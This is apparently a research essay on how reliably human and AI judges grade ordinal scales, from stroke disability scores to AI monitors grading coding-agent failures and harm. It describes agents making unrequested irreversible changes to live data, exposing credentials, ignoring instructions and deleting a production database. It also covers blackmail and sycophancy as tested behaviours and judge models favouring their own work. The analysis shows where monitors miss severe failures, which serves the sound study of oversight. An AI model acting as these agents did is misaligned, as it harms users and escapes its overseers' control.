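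Even when graders do disagree about a death, they may only be disagreeing about its date. van der Ende, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021), in *Added Value of a Blinded Outcome Adjudication Committee*, studied 500 patients whom a research nurse had interviewed by telephone and graded. A committee of neurologists then regraded them from the nurse's written reports. The committee changed 53 grades (10.6%), never by more than one step. One of these patients had died a day after the trial's 90-day outcome point, so the committee changed the grade from 6 to 5.

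### Agreement at each grade

Stroke researchers often say that the mRS is least reliable in the middle. Mandava and colleagues, for example, treat grades 2 to 4 as more prone to error than grades 0 and 1. The early studies were too small to establish this. Van Swieten's study had 100 patients, an average of fewer than 17 per grade, and Mandava and colleagues note that some other studies had no ratings at the ends of the scale.

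PRECIOUS had a much larger sample. Local investigators interviewed each survivor 90 days after the stroke, graded their disability and uploaded a recording of the interview. Three central raters graded the recording independently, and the researchers took the median of their grades. The table shows how often the local rater matched that median at each grade. It also shows the Warsaw results, sorted first by the stroke unit's grade and then by the rehabilitation ward's.

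| Grade | PRECIOUS, by the panel's grade | Warsaw, by the stroke unit's grade | Warsaw, by the rehabilitation ward's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 of 74 (72%) | no patients | no patients |
| 1 | 96 of 148 (65%) | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| 2 | 95 of 161 (59%) | 10 of 13 (77%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| 3 | 209 of 274 (76%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| 4 | 211 of 271 (78%) | 37 of 49 (76%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
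| 5 | 165 of 189 (87%) | 2 of 2 | 2 of 10 |

In PRECIOUS, agreement was lowest among patients with slight disability or none, improved as disability became more severe, and was highest at the severe end of the scale. It was lower for grades 0 and 1 together (67%) than for grades 2 to 4 (73%). Grade 2 had the lowest agreement of any grade, which fits the usual claim that raters agree least in the middle of the scale, but agreement was higher for both grade 3 and grade 4 than for grade 0.

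Even the result for grade 5 may reflect its position at the end of the scale rather than any special skill. A living patient cannot receive a 6, so grade 5, like grade 0, has only one neighbouring grade among survivors. Local raters matched the panel on 72% of patients in grades 1 to 4, and from that figure the threshold model predicts about 86% agreement for both end grades. Agreement was 87% for grade 5 but 14 percentage points below the prediction for grade 0, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance even with only 74 patients.

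The Warsaw figures show that agreement at a given grade can depend heavily on whose grades are used as the reference. Of the three grades with many patients, grade 3 has the lowest agreement when the stroke unit's grades are the reference and the highest when the rehabilitation ward's are. The physicians agreed on both of the patients whom the stroke unit graded 5, but on only two of the ten whom the rehabilitation ward graded 5. The rehabilitation physicians tended to give higher grades, which explains much of this reversal. The disagreements in PRECIOUS were more balanced, with the panel higher than the local rater for 122 patients and lower for 166, so the choice of reference probably matters less there. The panel's median was still an imperfect standard, since its three members were unanimous for only 55% of patients.

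*Validation of a German-language modified Rankin Scale structured telephone interview*, a smaller study, also found most of its disagreements at the mild end. It reports paired grades for 108 patients at each possible cut point. Twelve pairs disagreed about whether the patient was above grade 0, and ten about whether the patient was above grade 1. Only one pair disagreed at the cut point above grade 2, and one at the cut point above grade 3. However, no patient had a grade of 5, and a mildly affected group gives raters few chances to make mistakes at the severe end, so this study cannot show that the severe boundaries are easier to judge.

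### Why mild disability is hard to grade

Grades 3 and 4 differ largely in whether the patient can walk without help, which a rater can often see. To choose between grades 1 and 2, the rater must judge whether the patient has given up any former activities, which requires knowing how the patient lived before the stroke and whether the stroke caused the change. According to Strokengine, an online guide to stroke rehabilitation, the 1980s revision of Rankin's original scale reworded grades 1 and 2 because of concerns about ambiguity.

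A patient who is still in hospital has had little chance to resume former activities, so the rater has to guess. This may explain why raters in van Swieten's study agreed less about inpatients than about outpatients. The Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, a rehabilitation hospital in Chicago, lists the study's kappa as 0.51 for inpatients and 0.82 for outpatients.

Clinicians cannot reliably grade a patient's disability from a brief look without asking questions. In the randomised comparison of interview methods, raters guessed each patient's grade at first sight, before the formal assessment, and kappa for those guesses was only 0.16.

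Patients' own accounts can mislead as well. Some strokes cause neglect, a condition in which people fail to notice things on one side, including their own disability. The PRECIOUS researchers point out that such a patient may claim to have no problems even when a video of the interview plainly shows them. The same patient might get a 0 from a rater who relies on the answers and a 3 from one who watches closely.

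Grade 0 is hard to assign correctly because it requires the absence of every symptom, so a rater who overlooks even one gets the grade wrong. An overseer who gives an AI agent's work a 1 for harm faces a similar difficulty, because one harmful step anywhere in the run would make that grade wrong.

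## How human and model judges grade AI behaviour across the scale

Gupta and colleagues tested 11 models as judges for Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025. They compared the models' scores with human scores on 40 conversations covering 12 behaviours, such as blackmail and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Claude Opus 4.1's scores had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75.

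Gupta and colleagues sorted the scores into three ranges: low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). They found that Opus 4.1 matched humans best at the extremes, which they cared about most because they often use a threshold to decide whether a behaviour is present. But a threshold of 7 requires a judge to tell a 6 from a 7, and agreement about 1s and 10s is no evidence that it can.

### How much of Bloom's result the scale explains

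The low and high ranges each border only one other range, so a judge can misplace their conversations in only one direction. Suppose the true scores are spread evenly over the scale, and a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 grades everywhere. The threshold model then predicts that the judge will put about 80% of low conversations, 61% of medium ones and 85% of high ones in the right range. The high range has the highest rate because it is also the widest, with four grades instead of three. A judge with no special skill at the extremes would therefore show the same pattern as Bloom's judge.

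The sample is also too small to show much beyond that. With 40 conversations across three ranges, each range has only about 13. If a judge matched the human range for 11 of 13 high conversations and 8 of 13 medium ones, the 95% confidence intervals would be 58–96% and 36–82%, which overlap widely.

While developing Bloom, Gupta and colleagues refined the judge's prompts by looking at the mistakes Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 made. They acknowledge that this probably also helped both models reach the top of the ranking. Another judge model, or either of these two on a new kind of behaviour, might do worse.

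A second test comes closer to measuring accuracy, because the researchers knew the cause of the behaviour. They instructed models to show ten quirks, hid the instructions from the judge, and compared the scores with those of the same models without instructions. Bloom separated the two versions for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, which the uninstructed model showed about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a strong tendency over 50 conversations, but it doesn't show how accurately the judge grades a single conversation.

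Gupta and colleagues also used Bloom to run each of 50 scenarios five times, and found that scores varied most for scenarios with a middling average. Each run was a new conversation, so most of this variation probably came from the tested model behaving differently between runs rather than from the judge. A model that misbehaves fully in some runs and not at all in others gets a middling average, even though no single conversation was moderate. Part of the pattern is also unavoidable, because scores that average near either end of the scale have little room to vary.

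One judge, GPT-5, was least consistent about the conversations that showed the most of a behaviour. When it scored the same conversation repeatedly, its scores varied more as the average score rose.

### Judge models and planted failures

*Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a much larger test in which 16 judge models graded 2,904 coding sessions for severity from 1 to 10. An AI model had altered real sessions by inserting failures of five kinds: exposed credentials, exposed personal data, unwanted deletions, ignored instructions, and a broad group of safety and security problems. Each judge read the whole session and knew which kind of failure to grade, but not what the editing model had inserted or where.

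Knowing what a failure is does not determine how severe it is, so Apollo took its reference grades from a longer process. Several models, given full information about the inserted failure, scored each session, then reviewed and corrected the result. The researchers adjusted this process until it matched their own judgement in 99 of the 100 cases they checked. Apollo warns that because the reference grades still come from AI models, a judge can do well partly by grading the way those models do.

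Claude Opus 4.8 had the best rank correlation with the reference, about 0.90, and GPT-5.5 had the smallest average error of any single judge, at 0.90 of a grade. Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 correlated more strongly with each other (0.93) than either did with the reference. Related models also tended to make the same errors. The correlation between two judges' errors reached 0.78 among the Claude models and 0.76 among the GPT models. Mistakes in the reference could explain some of this correlation, because they would count as errors for every judge, but the Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. Two judges from the same family can therefore agree closely without giving much independent confirmation.

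Some judges also graded mild failures too high and severe ones too low. Random error can produce this pattern without any central tendency bias, because a grade at either end of the scale can only be wrong in one direction. Gemini 3.5 Flash's scores are harder to explain this way, because it graded moderate failures too low as well as severe ones.

Apollo published two cases to show how much judges can differ. In the first, a user asked an agent to fix a bug and write tests, and the agent ran a full production pipeline, making hard-to-reverse changes to live data. In the second, an agent saved a website token in a configuration file, although tokens of that type are public by design. Both cases have published scores from seven judges.

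| Judge model | Production run (reference 8) | Public token (reference 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

All seven judges graded the production run below its reference grade. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each gave the two cases the same score, although the reference grades are six points apart. An alarm set at 7 would go off for both cases with GPT-5.5's scores and for neither with Opus 4.8's. Apollo picked these cases to show differences, so they provide little evidence of how often such gaps occur, but they show that capable judges can disagree about a case near either end of the scale.

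Even this large study has few cases at the very top of the scale. Only 45 of the 2,904 sessions have a reference grade of 10, because it is hard to insert a catastrophe that looks plausible. If a judge graded 36 of those 45 correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from 66% to 89%. The 45 sessions are also spread over five kinds of failure, an average of nine each.

Judges' accuracy seems to depend a good deal on the kind of failure. A single judge's average error differed by up to about 0.9 of a grade between kinds, as much as GPT-5.5's average error overall. Nearly every judge did better on unwanted deletions, and most did worst on ignored instructions. This is probably because a deletion appears in the record as a definite event, while a judge has to work out what the user meant to decide whether an agent ignored an instruction.

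### Human ratings of harm

Among human raters, the clearest apparent support for the claim comes from *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that annotators agree most strongly on clear-cut cases. Six students labelled requests that people might send to an AI model as "completely safe", "uncertain safe", "uncertain harmful" or "completely harmful". The 225 requests labelled by at least two students produced 945 pairs of labels. Both labels were "completely harmful" in 23.9% of the pairs and "completely safe" in 15.6%.

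Those percentages are shares of all pairs, so a grade can have a high percentage simply because the students used it often. The agreement within a grade is the share of pairs in which both students chose it, divided by the share of labels it received. If 40% of the labels in these pairs were "completely harmful", then when one student chose that label, the other did too about 60% of the time. A middle grade with 10% of the labels would have the same level of agreement if both students chose it in 6% of the pairs.

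The four labels also measure confidence more than severity. One request labelled "completely harmful" was for an insult for someone with a hairy back, which would do little harm. The two middle labels mean that the student was unsure, and unsure people often lean in different directions. Ferrao and colleagues also chose difficult requests, keeping those that a set of classifiers rated between 35% and 65% likely to be harmful. When they merged the four labels into safe and harmful, kappa was 0.55.

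In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Van Doren and Ford (2025) tested four AI models that accept both text and images with 726 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Seventeen annotators then graded the responses on a severity scale from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). Agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, but it works with any number of raters.

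Annotators disagreed most often at the harmless end of the scale. They had to mark flat refusals, which the analysis treated as a separate grade 0, and they often differed over whether a response was a refusal or a harmless reply. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, this accounted for more than half of all disagreements. Both labels mean the response was harmless, so these disagreements don't measure how well people judge severity.

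Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, repeated the exercise with newer versions of the models, bringing the total to 82,256 ratings. Most disagreements were by one grade, and the most common was between 1 and 2. Much of this is because raters gave so many 1s. Grade 1 made up 67% of all ratings, so if raters had chosen grades at random in the same proportions, 84% of their disagreements would have included a 1.

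Agreement about harmless responses seems to depend on how a model avoids harm. The table gives the ratings for four of the eight models.

| Model | Flat refusal | Other grade 1 | Grades 2 to 5 | Exact agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 18% | 19% | 79% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 | 0.4% | 73% | 27% | 62% | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 13% | 76% | 11% | 64% | 0.28 |
| Pixtral 12B | 2% | 36% | 62% | 46% | 0.69 |

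Annotators gave a 1 to most responses from both GPT-4o and GPT-5, but they agreed with each other much more on GPT-4o's. GPT-4o usually refused outright, while GPT-5 almost always engaged with the prompt, so its annotators had to judge whether anything in the answer was mildly harmful. A refusal may be easy for anyone to recognise, as death is on the mRS. The comparison between the two models is imperfect because different annotators rated each one.

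The last two columns show that annotators gave identical grades more often for Claude Sonnet 3.5 than for Pixtral 12B, a model from the French company Mistral, yet alpha was much higher for Pixtral. Pixtral's responses ranged from harmless to extremely harmful, and a wide range raises alpha, as it raises a correlation. Nearly all of Claude's responses were harmless, which left little real variation for raters to agree about. The exact alphas are somewhat uncertain, since the earlier paper gives different values, 0.82 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, but both papers rank the four original models in the same order.

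### Disagreement about severe harm

Raters had more opportunity to disagree about severe harm with Pixtral 12B, which received grade 5 in 22% of its ratings, than with GPT-4o, which received it in 5%. More than 20% of the disagreements about Pixtral were at the harmful end of the scale, which Van Doren and Ford took as a sign that people perceive severe harm inconsistently. Random grading in the same proportions would have put only about 9% of the disagreements between grades 4 and 5, though disagreements between adjacent grades are always more common than chance would predict.

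The wording of the scale may be part of the problem. Grade 4 means significant harm "with long-lasting consequences", and grade 5 means severe harm that is potentially irreversible or highly damaging. Many harms fit both descriptions, so two annotators could agree that a response was terrible and still choose different grades. An alarm set to trigger at grade 4 or above would catch the response either way, but whether an alarm set at 5 caught it would depend on which annotator graded it.

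In *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), disagreement about serious harm extended to whether a response was harmful at all. The researchers collected 175 prompts on which AI models might harm disabled people. Four annotators with personal experience of disability graded how harmful each prompt was from 1 to 5, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.63. Alpha was lower, between 0.43 and 0.56, when they graded three aspects of severity as mild, moderate or severe: how urgently someone would have to respond, the legal consequences, and the harm to the person.

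The annotators disagreed partly because some graded more strictly than others. Their median grades for the prompts ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. That correlation is weaker evidence of a shared view than it appears, because averages over a category can hide disagreements about individual prompts.

Two annotators then labelled each of 525 model responses as harmful or safe. They disagreed on 143 (27%), and kappa averaged only 0.31. Prompts about erasure (ignoring a disability where it is relevant) had one of the highest average harm grades, 4.55 out of 5, but kappa for the responses to them was 0.18. Kappa was lower still for pity (0.09) and highest for physical harm and stereotyping.

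A dangerous prompt can receive a harmless response, so the high grades for erasure prompts do not mean the responses were extreme. That category also had only 30 responses. Even so, people who agree that a topic is serious may disagree about what counts as harm within it. Kim and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real differences among disabled people, because the same instructions produced close agreement about physical harm.

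OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 1% of the responses that the annotators had labelled harmful, and a hate-speech classifier flagged 2%. Those tools detect more obvious abuse, so they would have missed almost all of these responses whatever scale graders used afterwards.

### Broad levels and fine steps

A rater can tell safe material from unsafe well and still use the grades in between haphazardly. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) measured these two abilities separately in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*. In one of their datasets, people from different demographic groups scored AI-generated images from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), and expert raters labelled each image safe or unsafe according to written guidelines.

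The measure of broad distinctions shows whether unsafe images get higher scores than safe ones. The measure of fine steps is based on the share of images at each score that the experts called unsafe, which should rise with every step. Suppose that share is 5% for a score of 0, then 40%, 40% and 35% for scores of 1, 2 and 3, and 90% for a score of 4. These raters separate the clearly safe images from the clearly unsafe ones, but the experts were no more likely to call an image unsafe if the raters gave it a 3 than if they gave it a 1.

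East Asian and Latinx raters showed a milder version of this pattern. They separated safe images from unsafe ones about as well as other groups did, but they did worst on fine steps when the experts' labels were the reference. Among East Asian raters, the share of unsafe images did not rise consistently between scores of 1 and 3. This barely affected rank correlation, because rank correlation mostly reflects broad distinctions. A study that reports only a high rank correlation may therefore have little evidence that the middle grades mean anything.

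When Mishra and colleagues compared each group with the rest of the crowd, the groups of Black raters did worst on both measures, which was not the case when the reference was the experts' labels. A group can get a low value because it sees harms that the others miss. The experts' labels also have only two values, so if the experts call both a bad image and a much worse one unsafe, a rater gets no credit for correctly giving them different scores, such as 3 and 4.

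### Judging the quality of work

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compares how AI judges and people grade the quality of work on three software engineering tasks. Human raters had graded 1,163 short summaries of code, 400 commit messages (notes that describe a change to a program) and the readability of 124 pieces of code. He and colleagues sorted these items by how much the human raters agreed about them.

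The study sorts cases by how much raters agree, not by quality, so it can't show whether judges do better at the ends of a quality scale. Raters can all agree that one summary is mediocre but disagree about whether another is excellent. The study does test the related idea that cases clear to people are also clear to AI judges.

The model judges generally did not match human grades closely, even on code summaries that all three human raters had graded the same for how adequately they covered the content. On these summaries, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the human grade was 0.63 for Java and 0.68 for Python. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, scored between 0.52 and 0.68 on the same items. Human agreement on unanimous items is 1 by definition, which is a demanding standard, but a judge that graded these items as people did would come close to it.

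Alpha can also be misleading on such items. For unanimous commit messages, Opus 4.8's alpha was 0.81 on how well the message described the change, but −0.03 on how well it explained the reason for the change. He and colleagues attribute the very low values for explanations to a skewed distribution of grades. Skewed grades also made raters look unreliable on Claude Sonnet 3.5's responses, which were mostly harmless.

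GPT-4-turbo appeared to outperform people on the most disputed code summaries, but the researchers had picked these summaries because the human raters disagreed, which guaranteed low human agreement. The model's alpha with the median human grade for content was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while agreement among the human raters was close to zero. If two raters give a summary a 1 and a 5, the widest gap the scale allows, any third rater who gives it a 3 matches their median exactly.

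To measure this effect, He and colleagues put a human in the judge's place. They set aside one of the three raters, picked the summaries on which the other two disagreed, and compared the third rater with those two. The third rater's apparent lead in alpha was 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, larger than GPT-4-turbo's leads of 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. Selecting summaries this way can therefore produce all of GPT-4-turbo's apparent lead.

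A second flaw in the usual comparison is that researchers score the judge against the median of several people, but score people against each other. A median is steadier than any one rater, so it is easier to agree with. On disputed commit messages, GPT-4's agreement with the human median was 0.63 for how well the message explained the reason for the change, compared with 0.40 between human raters. When the researchers scored each person against the median of the others, the human figure rose to 0.57, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Across all items, people were ahead on every criterion in all three tasks, although their lead on readability could be due to chance. The newer models were not consistently better.

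Judges have a harder task when they must choose between several answers to the same question. In a best-of-four test published in March 2026, a judge model's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference, but its choices captured only 21% of the possible gain. Much of the gap may arise because four answers to one question are usually closer in quality than answers to different questions.

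Model judges may also favour their own work. The research group Epoch AI tested recent models on tasks from its own work and reported in November 2026 that the models preferred their own output to better human work. A judge with this preference would be least useful where human work is best, because it would rank the better piece below its own.

Judge models may detect faults more easily than merit. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 as the models graded 1,600 news summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The researchers looked for features, or recurring patterns in that activity, that appeared disproportionately with summaries experts had rated well or badly. In seven of the eight combinations of model and criterion, more features were associated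 with bad summaries than with good ones. For consistency with the source article, Gemma 3 had 66 features associated with bad summaries and 21 with good ones.

A count of features is only indirect evidence, since one strong feature could be more useful than twenty weak ones. The comparison also treats grades 1 to 3 as bad and grades 4 and 5 as good, so it can't show whether the models distinguish excellent summaries from merely good ones, as grading at the top of the scale requires.

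The same activity often predicted the experts' grades better than the judges' own scores did. Haldar and colleagues trained a simple statistical model, called a probe, to predict those grades from the features. For coherence, the probe's alpha with the experts was 0.68, compared with 0.50 for Gemma 3's own scores. For fluency, the probe reached 0.56, while Gemma 3's alpha was −0.42, which means its scores disagreed with the experts more than chance would. Some of a judge's error may therefore arise when it turns an assessment into a grade. However, the probe had the advantage of learning from the experts' grades, and summaries of the same articles could appear in both its training and test data. On consistency, Gemma 3's own scores matched the experts better than the probe did.

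## Cases where judges fail at the extremes

A test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health advice tool, contradicts the claim that judges are most reliable at the extremes. In January 2026, researchers at the Mount Sinai health system in New York began testing how well the tool judges urgency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) reports that it judged most cases of middling urgency correctly, but only 48% of emergencies and 35% of complaints that needed no doctor.

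ChatGPT Health graded patients rather than the behaviour of an AI system, but like an overseer, it had to read a description and choose one of several ordered grades.

### Two emergencies and four minor complaints

The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as test results. They gave the tool each of the 60 case descriptions 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. This produced 960 answers, for each of which the tool had to choose one of four letters.

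Three physicians independently set the correct level for each vignette, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.90. For half of the vignettes, they accepted two neighbouring levels. The table covers the other half, for which they accepted only one.

| Correct advice | Scenarios | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
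| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department | 2 | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

Some reports mistook the accuracies at the two ends for error rates. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), for example, calls the tool most error-prone in non-urgent cases (35%) and emergencies (48%). The true error rates are 65% and 52%, so the mistake makes the tool look more accurate than it was.

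Accuracy should have been higher at the ends because of the scale itself. The tool was right 84% of the time at the two middle levels. From that figure, the threshold model predicts about 92% at the ends, but both results are far below this.

However, the emergencies came from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. A reviewer made this point in the journal's *Peer Review File*, and added that the figure of 960 answers overstates the amount of testing because the 16 variations hardly changed the tool's advice.

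The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 answers. Adding these to the original 64 answers raises accuracy on emergencies to 83%, about the same as in the middle of the scale. Both this figure and the original 48% depend on an arbitrary mix of scenarios. The extra tests took place more than two weeks later, so OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime.

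At the harmless end, much of the error came from missing information. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) shows that accuracy on non-urgent cases was 66% with test results and 5% without them. For a patient with a sore throat, the tool advised staying at home every time when the vignette included a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection. Without the test, it advised seeing a doctor in 13 of 16 answers. The physicians still counted "monitor at home" as the correct answer, although the vignette no longer included the evidence that ruled out strep.

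People also find it hard to recognise when a complaint needs no doctor. In the randomised trial in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, participants first judged cases without help. They were right about roughly 83% of non-emergencies and 64% to 68% of emergencies, but only 13% to 16% of cases suitable for self-care.

Other tests of AI models found no weakness at the severe end. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models generally recognised emergencies well, but they often confused cases that needed routine outpatient care with cases that could be observed at home.

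### How the answer format changes the result

OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, according to the medical news site Pulse Today. One difference is that people asking about their health don't usually demand a single-letter answer. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much this difference mattered. They posted their reply in March 2026 and later revised it substantially. ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, so they tested general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

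In their first experiment, the researchers wrote an asthma case and gave it to five models 25 times in each format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. The count rose from 6 to 25 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 0 to 25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats. The forced choice therefore caused the failure in three of the five models.

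The second experiment, which used the original 60 vignettes and six models, suggested the opposite. The researchers rewrote each vignette as a message a patient might send, without changing the facts, and collected letter answers and free-text answers for each wording. The table shows how often the models recommended less than emergency care for the four emergency vignettes.

| Wording | Letter | Free text |
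|---|---|---|
| Original vignette | 17% | 35% |
| Patient's message | 21% | 50% |

Forcing a choice removed much of the failure here. When the patient with ketoacidosis had no test results, the tested models advised them in free text to check their glucose and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high. Two judge models had to convert this advice into one of the four levels and often chose "within 24–48 hours". When the tested models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose the emergency department all 12 times.

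Each format produced its own answer, so Fraile Navarro and colleagues cannot fully distinguish changes in the advice from changes in how the judges scored it. In March they argued that natural conversation generally rescues the models' performance, but they no longer do. Overall accuracy on the 60 vignettes stayed between 79% and 84% in all four formats, so an evaluator who looked only at that figure would have missed the large swings on emergencies.

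The format effect also appears inside smaller open models. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell from the internal activity of two Gemma 3 models and Qwen3-8B whether a case might need emergency care. The probe's score was how often it ranked such a case above another one, where 50% is chance. While the models were reading the case, the probe scored 95–100%, regardless of the answer format. When the models chose an answer letter, the score fell to 80–88% for the Gemma models and to about chance for Qwen.

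The models therefore held information about urgency that was harder to find when they had to choose a letter. Haldar and colleagues' probes suggested that judge models lose information in a similar way between assessing a text and grading it. The evidence is only correlational. When the triage researchers altered the internal features linked to the format, at most 2 of 60 answers changed. The direction of the effect also varied. With patient-style messages, the smallest Gemma model was 17 percentage points more accurate in free text than with letters, while the larger one was 10 points less accurate. When answers differed between the two formats, they were usually one level apart.

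The evidence that ChatGPT Health failed on asthma partly holds up against these objections. When the vignette included test results, the six models in the replication chose the emergency department in all 12 of their letter answers, while ChatGPT Health advised waiting in 13 of 16. Other models could therefore get the case right in the same format, although the replication tested only one of the 16 variations. The version with symptoms alone is weaker evidence, because most models recommended less than emergency care for it in every format, and the physician who audited the replication did not think emergency care was the only defensible answer.

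These results show that judges can fail badly on cases at the end of a scale. Stroke and asthma had the same correct grade, but ChatGPT Health was right about stroke in all 32 answers and about asthma in only 4 of 32. The results don't support a general error rate of 52% for AI models on emergencies.

### Central tendency bias

Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to central tendency bias, the habit of avoiding the end grades. They suggest that extreme cases may be rare in the model's training data. But the tool's errors at the two middle levels don't fit this explanation. A rater that avoids the end grades should confuse those two levels with each other. Of ChatGPT Health's 46 errors there, 43 were towards the ends of the scale. In 35 of these, the tool gave the top grade, sending patients to the emergency department when a doctor's visit within 24–48 hours was correct.

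*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) found clearer signs of the bias. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet graded 597 drawings from a test for cognitive impairment, in which a person draws a clock showing ten past eleven. Clinicians grade these drawings from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate), and the set included about 100 at each grade.

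The models gave too few 0s and 5s, and too many 1s and 4s. GPT-5, the most accurate of the four, gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. These errors are not counted if any grade within one of the right answer is accepted as correct. By that measure, GPT-5 was right 92% of the time, about as often as the best image model the researchers had trained on such drawings (91%).

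GPT-5's errors at the two ends of the scale seem to have different causes. It gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that deserved a 0, but to only 2 of the 100 that deserved a 1. It could partly tell the two groups apart, but its threshold for giving a 0 was too strict. At the top, it gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings that deserved a 5 and to 26 of those that deserved a 4. A rater who recognised the best drawings but disliked giving 5s would still give them more often to the better group. The figures for the top therefore look more like an inability to tell a 4 from a 5 than the reluctance to use extreme grades that Zhang and colleagues see at both ends.

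The researchers then changed the prompt to test two possible causes:

| Prompt for GPT-5 | Average error (grades) | 0s graded correctly | 5s graded correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written scale only | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| Written scale and 30 graded examples | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
| Written scale without medical terms | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

The examples helped much more at the top, as one would expect if GPT-5 had been unsure how a 5 differs from a 4. Removing the medical terms made the grades worse overall, so caution about making a diagnosis probably doesn't explain the compression. *MADRAG* (2026), a study of essay scoring, also found that graded examples reduced the bias. Having several AI models debate a score helped much less.

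How much compression matters depends on the cut point. Zhang and colleagues counted any score of 3 or below as a sign of impairment. A drawing that gets a 1 instead of a 0, or a 4 instead of a 5, stays on the same side of that cut point, so the most common errors at the ends had no effect on screening. But larger errors led Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet to wrongly flag about 70% of the people whose drawings deserved a 4 or 5, compared with 19% for GPT-5. If only a score of 0 had triggered an alarm, GPT-5 would have missed about 65% of the worst drawings.

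Essay scores show stronger compression. Jordan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *MAGIC*, found that Gemma 3 12B's scores for 48 essays stayed close to the average, while human scores covered the full range. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) reports the same for every model it tested. On average, the models gave 4.00 to essays that people scored 6 and 2.15 to essays that people scored 1. One model, Kimi K2.6, had an average bias of almost zero (−0.01) because its errors at the two ends cancelled out.

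Some compression is a sensible response to uncertainty. Suppose a judge perceives a severity x with random error. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is

μ + λ(x − μ), where λ = V / (V + σ²)

Here μ is the average severity of all cases, V is the variance of their true severity and σ² is the variance of the judge's error. On a scale from 1 to 10, suppose μ is 5.5, true severity has a standard deviation of 3 and the judge's error has a standard deviation of 1.5. Then λ is 0.8, and a case that looks like a 10 gets an estimate of 9.1. Moving estimates toward μ in this way reduces the average error, but it can keep a catastrophe from triggering an alarm set at 10.

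This may explain much of the compression in the essay scores. The typical correlation between model and human scores was about 0.53. A judge with that correlation would minimise its squared error if its scores had about 0.53 times the spread of the human scores. The typical model's scores had 0.62 times the human spread, so that model compressed the scale no more than its limited information justified. Stretching the scores over the full range would not help the models distinguish a good essay from an excellent one.

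### Severe failures that are hard to notice

Visibility is how easily an overseer can notice a failure from the evidence they normally see. It doesn't always increase with severity, as four cases involving a coding agent show.

- **Severe and visible.** An agent deletes a company's production database, as happened at PocketOS. Customers lose access, and the company soon knows that something is wrong even if no overseer is watching. Almost everyone gives the case a 10.
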